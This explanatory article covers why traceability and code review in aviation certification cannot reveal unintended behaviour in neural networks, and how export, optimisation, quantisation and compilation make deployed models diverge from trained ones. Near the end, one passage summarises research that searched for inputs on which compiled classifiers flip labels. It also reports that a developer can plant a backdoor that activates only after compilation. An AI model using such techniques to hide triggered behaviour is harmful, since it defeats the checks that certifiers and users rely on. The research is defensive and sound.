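# Why traceability and code review miss unintended behaviour in implemented machine-learning models, and what can be checked instead

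## What are traceability and code review meant to guarantee?

Traceability and human code review are two long-established checks on safety-critical software (software whose failure can injure or kill people). Traceability means recording links, in both directions, between a program's requirements (what it must do), its design, its code and its tests. In a code review, people read the source code and judge whether it is correct and matches the requirements. Both practices are used in more than one industry. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which covers cars, robots and health care, lists requirements tracing and code analysis among the traditional methods.

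Traceability and code review are meant to assure engineers that software does what its requirements call for and nothing else. The second part matters because an unrequested feature can sit harmlessly in a program for years, without anyone knowing it is there, and then act for the first time in an emergency. Engineers call this unintended behaviour, or unintended function. Civil aviation has developed the checks against it in great detail, and aviation engineers have also done much of the work on whether those checks remain effective for machine-learning models.

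### One requirement, from the aircraft down to the processor

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls the same text ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, reports that the series began in 1982, a committee finished the present version in November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. DO-178C's stated purpose is to guide the production of software that "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety" matching the airworthiness rules. It consists of objectives, and developers may propose their own ways of meeting them if the certification authority agrees.

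An invented example shows the chain. Suppose the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft decide that it must warn the crew when it is below 1,000 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. That is a system requirement; call it S-7. The software team turns it into a high-level requirement, H-31: the software shall switch the gear warning on whenever the measured height is below 1,000 feet and the gear sensor does not report "locked". From this the team derives low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly. L-31.1 sets the warning to off at the start of each cycle. L-31.2 sets it to on if the height is below 1,000 and the gear signal is 0. The programmer then writes:

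```
1  warning = 0;
2  if (height < 1000 && gear_locked == 0)
3      warning = 1;
4  if (bench_mode == 1)
5      warning = 0;
```

A compiler translates this source code into object code, the binary instructions that the processor executes. Testers run the object code to check it against the requirements. The warning should come on at 900 feet with the gear unlocked, and stay off at 1,100 feet or with the gear locked. They also enter abnormal values, such as a negative height, to see whether the code handles them correctly.

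At each step, the team records which earlier item each new item came from. NASA's software engineering handbook describes a matrix for these records. Engineers fill it in from left to right as the work proceeds, so anyone can later trace an item back to its source by reading from right to left.

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Source lines | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
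| S-7 | H-31 | L-31.1 | 1 | 1,100 ft, unlocked: off; 900 ft, locked: off |
| S-7 | H-31 | L-31.2 | 2–3 | 900 ft, unlocked: on |
| none | none | none | 4–5 | none |

Tracing from requirements to code shows which requirements nobody has implemented. Tracing from code back to requirements also reveals code that no requirement accounts for, such as lines 4 and 5. Perhaps the programmer added a switch to silence the warning in the workshop and forgot to take it out. Every test passes, because no tester has any reason to set `bench_mode` to 1. In flight, a stray value in that variable would silence the warning when the crew needed it.

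Once someone notices the empty cells, the team can delete the two lines and run the tests again. If maintenance staff need the switch, the team can instead write a requirement for it. Because no higher requirement covers the switch, the team must also pass the new requirement to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, since they may never have considered a gear warning that someone can turn off.

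DO-178C addresses this kind of case in its objective for links between low-level requirements and source code, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-verification tools. The links let engineers verify that "no source code implements an undocumented function" and that the low-level requirements are completely implemented.

### The inference behind the method

DO-178C contains little explanation of why all this should make an aircraft safe. Holloway reconstructed the missing reasoning in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. If the requirements include everything necessary for adequate safety, and the software meets all of them, then the software is adequately safe. Holloway points out that correctness does not generally imply safety. It does here only because a separate process, outside DO-178C, has already analysed the hazards and put the results into the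 requirements.

Traceability is also meant to guard against unintended functionality. If every requirement can be traced forward to code and tests, nothing is missing, and if every line of code can be traced back to a requirement, nothing is extra. A program that passes both checks should therefore contain what people asked for and no more. This gives confidence but not proof. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes the standard's phrase, "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality".

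The backward half of this inference assumes that each line of code does something identifiable, and that a competent person can tell what by reading it. For ordinary code, this assumption is so natural that it is usually left unstated. A reader can see that line 5 sets the warning to zero, and can ask who wanted it. Darren Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace who helped to write DO-178C, makes the same observation in the abstract of a talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*. He says that in current practice, engineers associate unintended behaviour with an identifiable feature of the structure, such as specific lines of code.

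Human reviewers can catch errors that the matrix cannot, because a link only records someone's assertion that two items belong together. If the programmer had listed lines 4 and 5 under L-31.1, which is about switching the warning off, the matrix would have had no empty cells. A reviewer who compared the lines with the requirement would have seen that L-31.1 does not mention a bench mode. Reviewers also catch errors in code that is correctly linked to a requirement, such as a height in metres where the requirement specifies feet. They check the requirements for accuracy and consistency before anyone writes code from them. A third check, structural coverage, measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, and would probably have drawn attention to line 5 as well.

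For the most critical software, if the compiler generates object code that nobody can trace directly to source statements, developers must verify that code separately. A typical example is a check that the compiler inserts to stop a program reading past the end of a list. The traditional method therefore already allows for a translation tool adding something nobody wrote, at least where a person can find the addition and say what it does.

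Holloway reported in 2012 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, and he took this as good evidence that the reasoning implicit in the standard is adequate. He added that because the reasoning is implicit, it is hard to analyse *why* it is adequate. Holloway and Graydon had the same difficulty when they set out the whole argument as a diagram. In many places, neither the standard nor its supporting document contained a reason why meeting a given group of objectives should be enough, so they had to add a statement that it was.

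In their diagram, the main argument goes from system requirements to high-level requirements to object code. They first put low-level requirements in the main argument too, then moved them, along with source code, into a supporting argument about how much confidence the evidence justifies. Several experts on the standard agreed with the move. On this reading, tracing and reviewing individual lines of code is a way to become more certain that the software is correct, and another method might in principle provide the same certainty.

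### What each assurance level demands

The safety assessment assigns each piece of software on an aircraft an assurance level, from E (lowest) to A (highest), according to the worst that could happen if it failed. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below, so only level A software has to go through the full method.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | What developers must show |
|---|---|---|
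| E | No safety effect | Nothing under DO-178C |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements with links to system requirements; tests of the object code against them |
| C | Major | In addition, low-level requirements and source code, with links and checks between them |
| B | Hazardous | In addition, independence for many checks, including whether source code complies with low-level requirements |
| A | Catastrophic | Independence for still more checks |

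Independence means that someone other than the author carries out the check. The required structural coverage also becomes stricter from C to A.

Any problem with tracing lines of code begins at Level C, because Level D requires no links to source code. At Level D the software is in effect a black box, and developers trace system requirements to high-level requirements and then to tests. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) relied on this in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They concluded that a machine-learning component could meet every Level D objective, given some assumptions about how its developers work, even though they thought traceability was unachievable for the model itself.

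### From data to a running network

The machine-learning models at issue are mostly neural networks. The arithmetic inside one is simple. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of an industry research project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a network as layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually adds a further constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest alone. For a node with two inputs:

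output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b)

With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 1, the sum is 1 − 0.6 + 1, so the node outputs 1.4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −1, so the node outputs 0. The formula and the code that computes it are the same in both cases. A network repeats this step many times, using the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) tabulates studies whose networks range from about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases) to more than 138 million.

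An algorithm sets these numbers, the network's weights, during training. A program feeds the network a large set of examples, and a "loss function" measures how far each output is from the desired one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process until performance is good enough. The developers choose the examples, the shape of the network and the measure of success, but not the individual weights, which result from those choices.

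Vidot and colleagues divide the path to a working product into three stages. In the first, people collect data, clean it, label it with the right answers and split it into sets for training, validation and testing. In the second, they train the network, tune its settings, test it and freeze it. The frozen network, with its structure and learned numbers (weights), is the *trained model*, which exists in the development environment. In the third stage, implementation, engineers optimise and convert the trained model for the target hardware, generate binary code from it and load that code into the device. The model that runs on the device is the *deployed model*, which aviation documents usually call the inference model. It does not keep learning in flight, since aviation work so far concentrates on networks whose weights stay fixed after training.

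Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that models are trained on high-performance machines, using tools and programming languages that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, while the finished model has to run on a small flight computer with limited resources.

### Two ways for unintended behaviour to get in

A network can learn something its developers did not want. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that identified bears mainly by the snow in the background. Mislabelled or unrepresentative data can have similar effects. The unintended behaviour is then already in the trained model, so every faithful copy will have it too.

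Even if the trained model is fine, the deployed model may differ from it. The node above outputs 1.4. Suppose the system raises an alert whenever that output exceeds 1.3, and a conversion tool rounds each weight to the nearest quarter to save memory. The weight of −0.2 becomes −0.25, the output falls to 1.25, and the system no longer raises an alert. These numbers are invented, but Bezzecchi and colleagues call the general problem "deployment divergence" and warn of subtle discrepancies between the training and deployment environments unless engineers control them rigorously.

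The two problems need different fixes, because a flawless conversion would still carry the mistake about snow into the product, and better training data would not fix the rounding.

### The argument against the two checks

The argument examined here is that a network's behaviour depends mainly on weights that no requirement specifies and no reader can interpret, while the code around them is general-purpose arithmetic. Engineers could therefore link every line to a requirement and read every line carefully without finding out whether the program does something nobody asked for. This would be true whether the behaviour was introduced during training or while tools were converting, optimising and compiling the model.

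Parts of this argument were in circulation by 2020. AVSI judged that existing tools and processes could not certify safety-critical systems containing trained models, because the models are difficult to interpret and to trace to requirements. In slides from September of that year, Cofer stated that nothing in the source code of a learned component can be traced to design intent. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (April 2021), which EUROCAE published as *ER-022*, is a joint statement of concerns from the two standards bodies, which were preparing new guidance. It reviews the existing standards to establish how and why engineers cannot rely on them for machine learning. Vidot and colleagues, writing from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, drew a contrast with ordinary software, in which developers can justify each line as implementing some requirement.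 They described a trained algorithm as one large mathematical expression with no such links, so traceability can no longer show that the implementation is complete. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) extended the claim from lines of code to layers, neurons and weights, none of which represents a design choice that can be traced to a specific requirement.

One recent restatement of the argument, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), attributes the problem partly to outputs that are "non-deterministic by design". For a network with frozen weights, that seems mistaken, or at least overstated, because the same operations in the same order on the same input give the same answer. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe such outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. The argument does not depend on randomness, since a program can behave the same way every time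 and still do something nobody requested.

A more important difference is where the unintended behaviour comes from. Vidot and colleagues attribute it to the learning phase, and their survey excludes the implementation stage. In 2023, Cofer asked how to show that *training* had introduced nothing unintended. Bezzecchi and colleagues list deployment divergence among the concerns they credit to AVSI and the joint statement, but separately from traceability. Applying the argument to conversion, optimisation and compilation therefore extends it beyond these early versions, and that extension depends on whether those steps change what a model does.

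## How does implementation change what a trained model does?

After training, a model usually passes through several tools before it first runs on the target hardware. Engineers export it to a format that other software can read. An optimiser simplifies it, another tool may store its numbers with fewer bits, and a compiler produces machine code for a processor that performs many calculations at once. The order varies between projects, and some tools cover more than one step.

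A bug in a tool can change the model's outputs at any of these steps. Outputs can also change when every tool works as intended, because several steps only approximate the original calculation. Engineers can fix a bug once they find it, but when the change comes from an intended approximation, they have to decide whether the deployed model is still close enough to the trained one.

### Export to an exchange format

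Developers usually train networks in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework represents the model as a computational graph of operations, their connections and weights. A flight computer is unlikely to run PyTorch, so engineers export the graph to a framework-neutral format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange).

A correctly exported model defines the same mathematical function as the original, but each environment uses its own code to carry out the operations. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can lead to differences. The report came from a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. Two versions of an operation may treat the edges of an image differently, or give a different meaning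 to a parameter or its default value. The environments may also encode the input differently. For example, a network trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 will give wrong answers if the new environment supplies values between 0 and 255, even if every weight is correct.

Export also has to switch the model from training to normal use. During training, many networks use dropout, which disables randomly chosen nodes so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one. They may also use batch normalisation, which rescales values using the average and spread of the current group of examples. In normal use, dropout should be off and batch normalisation should use a fixed average and spread. A converter that leaves either one in training mode produces a different model.

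Some operations have no single counterpart in the format a model is converted to. For example, PyTorch has one operation that finds the largest value in each row and its position, whereas ONNX needs two. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) examined 200 closed problem reports about the tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. About three quarters of the defects arose where the converter replaces one operation with another. In a third of the reported failures, the converted model no longer computed the same thing as the original. Defective conversions were more common for unusual models. Because the sample consists of problem reports, it can't be used to estimate how often converters fail. Jajal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 10 of 36 conversions between frameworks had failures.

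### Optimising the graph

Next, an optimiser rewrites the graph to make it run faster. Operator fusion merges successive operations, so the processor doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Constant folding works out fixed expressions in advance, replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120. Rewrites like these preserve the mathematical function, but they can change the model's output, because a computer rounds the result of almost every operation and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Cima and colleagues suggested that it might be easy to prove that such rewrites leave the model unchanged, but a proof about the mathematical function would not cover these rounding differences.

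Networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. This format can hold 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but the next whole number it can hold is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again after rounding, and the order of a simple sum decides its result:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the first of these sums to show the effect of precision, since double precision gives the correct answer of 1. But the same error occurs in double precision at 2⁵³.

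An optimiser that regroups operations can cause this kind of change without making a mistake. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled a tiny model with two operations and looked at the result. The compiler had fused them as follows:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

The original and fused versions are equal in algebra but can give different results on a computer. Suppose a machine rounds to three significant digits after each operation, and x is 97.6, so 0.1x is 9.76. The original version computes 9.76 + 0.3 = 10.06, which the machine rounds to 10.1, and then subtracts 0.1 to get 10.0. The fused version computes 9.76 + 0.2 = 9.96, which is more accurate. Because the trained model also only approximates the mathematical function, engineers cannot tell from a difference between the trained and deployed models which one is closer to that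 function.

Optimisers also have bugs. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, ran 130 public models through the ONNX Optimizer, a standard tool for this step, and compared each model with its optimised version on ordinary test data. They found 15 bugs, which affected 9 of the tool's 47 kinds of rewrite as well as its general code. With default settings, the optimiser crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of the 130 models.

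After optimisation, 28 of the 93 image classifiers ranked the possible labels differently. The first choice never changed, and the differences appeared only in the lists of the five or ten most likely labels. Most were tiny, though in one version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 13% of the top-ten lists changed. Most of the affected models changed because the optimiser silently upgraded older files to a newer version of the ONNX format.

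A second cause was a faulty fusion. The optimiser wrote out the batch normalisation formula as a series of separate operations, when it should have merged the normalisation into the preceding operation by adjusting that operation's weights. The formula could be mathematically equivalent to the original, so part of the difference may be rounding, but Louloudakis and Rajan count the faulty fusion as a fault because the tool did not do what it was designed to do.

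Optimisation had a larger effect on the object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, but comparing labels alone would have missed it. For two versions of the YOLOv3 detector, the boxes before and after optimisation overlapped by only about 85% on average (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover), although the detectors still found almost exactly the same objects. This would hardly matter for a program that counts aircraft in a photograph, but a system that estimates an aircraft's distance from the size of its box would give different answers.

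### Quantisation

Quantisation stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. Engineers use it when the target hardware has little memory or works much faster with whole numbers. Unlike fusion, it discards information by design.

Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −1 and 1.55, and engineers want to store them as 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. They first calculate a scale, s, by dividing the width of the range by the number of steps available:

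s = (1.55 − (−1)) / (2⁸ − 1) = 2.55 / 255 = 0.01

They also need a whole number z, called the zero-point, to shift the results into the integer range. Here z is 28. In the version of the formula that Cima and colleagues give, a number x becomes

Q(x) = round(x / s) − z

and the deployed model recovers an approximate value from

x′ = s × (Q(x) + z)

A weight of 0.537 becomes round(53.7) − 28 = 54 − 28 = 26. Converting back gives 0.01 × (26 + 28) = 0.54, so the weight has grown by 0.003. A weight of 0.543 also becomes 26, so the difference between the two weights is lost. The invented node in the previous section, whose weight of −0.2 became −0.25, used the same formula with a scale of 0.25 and a zero-point of 0.

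For weights inside the range, the error is at most half a step, or 0.005. When a node adds up a thousand products, many of these errors will cancel out, but if all the inputs were 1 and every error had the same sign, the sum could be off by as much as 5.

Engineers often also quantise the values that pass between layers, whose range depends on the input. *Dynamic* quantisation calculates a new scale for each input, which takes extra time. *Static* quantisation fixes the scale beforehand, using a sample of typical inputs. Suppose no value in that sample exceeded 1.55. If an unusual input then produces a value of 3, the deployed model will cut it off at 1.55, an error hundreds of times larger than the largest rounding error, which is half a step. The deployed model may therefore differ most from the trained one in conditions that the sample did not include.

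Quantisation can change what a model does even when the code has no bugs. In quantisation-aware training, developers simulate the rounding while the network is still learning, so that the weights can adapt to it. The network still loses some accuracy, but it does so before developers test the trained model. Cima and colleagues warn that quantisation *after* training fundamentally changes the model and risks invalidating what engineers had established about the original.

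The same is true of pruning, which removes weights or whole nodes that contribute little and is usually followed by a little more training. In one experiment that Cima and colleagues review, researchers removed about 30% of an image classifier's calculations, and its error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. Although the average error rate barely changed, the two networks may fail on different images. Cima and colleagues add that traceability may be hard to demonstrate through repeated rounds of removal and retraining.

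### Compilation

A model compiler translates the graph into code for a particular processor. Its front end simplifies the graph, often with fusions like those above. Its back end then generates the code, rearranging loops and grouping calculations to suit the processor, which changes the order of operations again. Hardware makers also supply several implementations of common operations, and software can search for the fastest one for a given processor and input size. The same model may therefore produce slightly different outputs when compiled for two different chips.

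Compiler bugs can have much larger effects. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes one in ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX models, that affected an operation for rearranging an image's values. For an input with values a, b, c, d in one channel and e, f, g, h in another, the ONNX definition requires the order a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h. The compiler's version returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. Only the first and last values were in the right place, so the next layer would have multiplied most of the others by weights meant for different values. Someone who knew the ONNX definition could have found this mistake by reading the relevant part of the compiler, but in the deployed program it would look like an ordinary rearrangement of eight numbers.

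The most detailed evidence on silent errors concerns PyTorch's own compiler. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, collected 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without any crash or warning. The causes varied:

- In 25 cases, the compiler mishandled operations that overwrite data in memory. Typically it lost track of the fact that two names referred to the same data, so a change made through one name did not reach the other.
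- In 23 cases, the compiler generated faulty low-level code. More than half of these (13) were numerical problems, such as an unstable way of calculating a sensitive function. Most of the others involved special cases that the generated code did not handle.
- In 21 cases, the compiler broke a complex operation into simpler ones incorrectly, for example by mishandling a negative parameter.
- In 18 cases, it misread the developer's program while building the graph. In one, it removed a necessary absolute-value calculation because it had classified it as dead code, meaning code with no effect on the result.
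- In 14 cases, it confused different ways of laying out data in memory, and in 5 it reused old compiled code that no longer applied.

A short test can easily miss such errors, as one bug in the last group shows. A small model was supposed to step through a stored list, returning 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so a test of four runs would have passed. The compiler did not track the model's internal counter, so it kept using code it had built for an earlier run. Li and colleagues also tried five existing tools for testing such compilers, which together found only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark.

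Other studies counted crashes as well as silent errors. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, analysed 123 bugs in the front end of PyTorch's compiler. One common cause was the flexibility of Python, in which most developers define their models. In one case, the compiler used the default rule for deciding whether two objects were equal instead of the developer's custom rule. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 42 confirmed new bugs in two other tools, TVM and ONNX Runtime, including 33 in the code that performs optimisations.

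| Study | Software | Bugs | Crashes | Silent differences in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louloudakis and Rajan | ONNX Optimizer | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | TVM and ONNX Runtime | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | PyTorch compiler, front end | 123 | 88 | 28 |

The other bugs were seven timeouts and a fault that only produced warnings. Crashes were the most common, which is reassuring up to a point, because a crash during development alerts engineers before they install anything. But as Yuan and colleagues note, crashes are easier to detect and report, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher than in these counts. Of the 138 compiler bugs that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority, Li and colleagues found that 57 produced wrong outputs, almost as many as caused crashes. Silent errors also reach finished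 products. In 2025, a compiler bug contributed to poor answers from Anthropic's Claude models.

These studies count bugs in the tools and do not measure how often the tools implement a typical model incorrectly. Most of the tools are large and general-purpose, and they change quickly. An aviation team could use a smaller set of features and keep to one version, which would probably expose it to fewer of these bugs.

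### Running on parallel hardware

A compiled program can still give different results from one run to the next on the same input. To add up thousands of numbers quickly, a graphics processor divides them among many cores and then combines the cores' partial sums. On some systems, the order in which it combines them depends on which core finishes first. If three partial sums are 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the total in single precision may be 0 on one run and 1 on the next.

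On such hardware, even a network with frozen weights can give different outputs for the same input from run to run. Szász and colleagues therefore treat each input as having a set of possible outputs. The variation also limits what a mathematical proof about the ideal network can guarantee. Such variation is normal for this hardware, and engineers can often avoid it by choosing a processor and settings that fix the order of calculations, though this usually makes the network slower.

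### When does a small deviation matter?

Rounding differences are usually minute, so their practical importance depends on what the system does with the result. A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest one. Suppose a trained model scores an object as follows:

aircraft: 0.4812034

bird: 0.4812032

The model chooses "aircraft" by a margin of 0.0000002. If compilation lowers the "aircraft" score by 0.0000004 to 0.4812030 and the "bird" score stays at 0.4812032, the deployed model chooses "bird". With a margin of 0.1, the same deviation would not change the choice. In general, if no score moves by more than d, the choice can change only where the top two scores are within 2d of each other.

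Chen and colleagues built their study around this difference between scores and decisions. They define three kinds of equivalent compilation. In their definitions, M(x) is the original model's scores on an input x, C(x) is the compiled model's scores, and argmax gives the label with the highest score.

| Definition | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | M(x) = C(x) for every possible input | Failed in all 18 settings |
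| Decision equivalence | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input | Failed for at least 31 of 100 popular models |
| Observable decision equivalence | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every input in a finite sample | Held in all 18 settings |

The 18 settings combined three compilers, three image classifiers and two kinds of processor. In each setting, the researchers ran 100 randomly chosen test images through the original model and its compiled version. The two versions' scores on the sample differed in every setting, but by at most about 0.0000004, and no label changed.

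They then compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, without altering them. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted the pixels step by step until the original model's top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different label. Where it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values and continued as long as the label still changed in at least 80% of trials. The search succeeded for 31 models. In those models, the changes are evidently not confined to single images, although the remaining pixel patterns were still large. Because the inputs came from a deliberate search, the figure of 31 does not measure how often a camera would record anything similar. Chen and colleagues also showed that a malicious developer can prepare a model that behaves normally until an unmodified compiler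 processes it.

A sample of 100 images cannot show that compilation changes labels rarely enough for a safety-critical system. If compilation changed the label for 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 would still contain no changes about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ProCerDCL*. They developed a method that keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough for a verdict, with a stated limit on the chance of error. For each input, they generated small random variations and tested whether compilation changed the label for more than 1 in 1,000 of them. Across 840 combinations of input and compiler, the rate was within this limit in 817 cases and above it in 4, and the test was inconclusive in 19. A rate above the limit does not by itself prove that the compiler has a bug, because correct reordering can also change labels near a tie.

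This is good evidence that compilation seldom changes a label near the inputs studied. It is weaker evidence for safety, because 1 in 1,000 is a lenient limit for some purposes. At that limit, a system that classifies ten images a second would give a different label every 100 seconds on average. The random variations also may not resemble the inputs a system receives in use.

Designers can easily plan for rounding noise by having the system treat a case as uncertain when the top two scores are almost equal, since the trained model barely favoured one label over the other. A margin of one part in a million would cover the deviations that Chen and colleagues measured on ordinary images. It would not help when static quantisation cuts a value of 3 to 1.55, or when a compiler bug makes the model return 5 instead of 7, because those errors can be large even when the trained model's top score is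 well ahead.

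## Why can traceability not reveal unintended behaviour in a trained model?

When a program contains a neural network, the trained model sits between the requirements and the code. Nobody knows a useful way to link the network's weights to the requirements. Engineers can link every layer and weight to something in the deployed model, but those links can be complete even if the program's behaviour has changed.

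### From weights up to requirements

An engineer who traces ordinary code back to its requirements looks for orphans, items that no requirement accounts for, such as the forgotten bench-mode switch in the gear warning. This works if the unwanted behaviour has its own lines of code, but in a neural network the weights that produce it may also produce intended behaviour.

Suppose an aircraft has two smoke detectors, and a requirement says that the system shall warn the crew when the higher of the two readings is 0.5 or more. A team trains a tiny network on the readings x and y, and training happens to produce this:

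h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

h₃ = max(0, y − x)

output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The system warns when the output is at least 1. For readings of 0.7 and 0.2, the nodes give 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the output is 1.4. The output is twice the higher reading whenever x + y is zero or more, so the network meets the requirement exactly for ordinary readings. But if faulty detectors report −2 and −0.5, the nodes give 0, 0 and 1.5, so the output is 1.5 and the system warns of smoke that neither detector has measured.

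No requirement calls for that warning, yet no part of the network exists only to produce it. The third node causes the false alarm, but the network also needs that node when the second detector reads higher. Without the node, readings of 0.2 and 0.7 would give an output of 0.9, and the system would miss real smoke. An engineer could link every weight to the smoke requirement and leave no empty cell in the traceability matrix. Someone could still find the fault in such a small network with a little algebra or by testing negative readings, but nothing in the matrix would indicate a fault.

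Vidot and colleagues begin their argument with the requirements. Nobody can fully describe in words what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so developers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and use them to complete the requirement. Developers cannot relate the weights learned from these images to particular requirements, so tracing can neither show that the model implements everything it should nor rule out that training has added unintended behaviour.

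Dmitriev and colleagues assume that people cannot understand a model's weights directly. It follows that people cannot map the weights to particular functions of the model, so the model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. The whole argument depends on this assumption, which methods for examining a network's internals could in principle disprove.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, go further and call it impossible to trace the impact of a single parameter on the output, which seems too strong. Training involves calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and anyone can similarly calculate a weight's effect on a particular output of the smoke network. For example, raising the weight on y in the third node from 1 to 1.1 changes the output for readings of 0.2 and 0.7 from 1.4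 to 1.47. Even with such calculations, engineers cannot say which requirement a weight serves.

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) argues that better record-keeping would not make a network's weights traceable to detailed requirements. If engineers could break a task such as recognising pedestrians into detailed requirements, they could program the pieces themselves. They use networks for tasks where decades of trying to do this have produced worse results, so the requirements that a weight might trace to were never written. The aviation regulator EASA (2026) accepts at least part of this argument, noting in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors that the behaviour of a data-driven system may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

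### Treating the model as the low-level requirements

Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to fit a network into DO-178C. The engineers responsible for the whole system train the network, then give the trained model to the software team as its low-level requirements. The model is detailed enough because it specifies every multiplication and addition. The team may also need a few written requirements, such as requirements for a library of matrix operations. The idea comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which engineers build an executable model, such as a diagram of a control system, and then produce code from it.

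The proposal lets reviewers trace the code to the model. If the program contains an operation that is not in the model, such as a leftover debugging switch, that operation is an orphan again and a reviewer can ask who wanted it. Testers also get a precise reference for what the code should compute.

It does not supply the missing link above the model. Each line of code now has a requirement, namely the model, but the weights in the model still have none. Aravantinos and Diehl draw the boundary in another place, and the gap moves with it:

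| Item in the ordinary chain | Dmitriev and colleagues | Aravantinos and Diehl |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Written requirements | Written requirements |
| Low-level requirements | The trained model | Training data, network architecture and training settings |
| Source code | Code that implements the model | Code for the architecture, plus the weights |
| Where the difficult link lies | Between written requirements and weights | Between training data and weights |

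DO-178C also allows for parameter files, such as configuration tables, that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, and a network's weights might be treated as one. But developers who use such a file must verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

At Level D, the missing link doesn't affect compliance, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. Level D does require a link from high-level requirements to system requirements, but in this scheme the same written requirements serve as both, so creating that link takes no work.

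In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried this on a network that finds airport signs in camera images so they can be read out to the pilot. One requirement was an average detection precision above 95%, and the network exceeded 99% on a mixture of simulated and real images. They concluded that the method could meet every Level D objective. Level D was a reasonable choice because the pilot can also see the signs and remains in charge. But the result shows only that a system can meet the Level D objectives without an account of where its weights came from, and it is not evidence that the network is free of unintended behaviour.

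The researchers also ran their tests on an ordinary PC instead of embedded hardware. They left out the embedded hardware step because they considered it not significantly different from the same step for conventional software. That is hard to accept, because converters, optimisers and compilers can change a model's outputs in many ways. A real Level D project could not skip the step, since it must test the program that will fly.

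From Level C upwards, developers must trace low-level requirements to high-level ones and report any that don't trace to one, such as a requirement for the workshop switch. If the model served as the low-level requirements, developers would have to identify which of its weights don't trace to a high-level requirement.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, ran into both problems when they upgraded the sign reader to Level C. They analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds. They met 14 directly and covered 4, which concern tests of the executable code, by testing the trained model instead. For the remaining 5, which included the two on tracing, they relied on a design change that added a second, differently built network and a monitor that suppresses the output when the two networks disagree. This may well limit the harm if only one network has learned something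 unwanted, but it doesn't make either network more traceable. The researchers left the most critical version of the system, at Level A or B, for future work.

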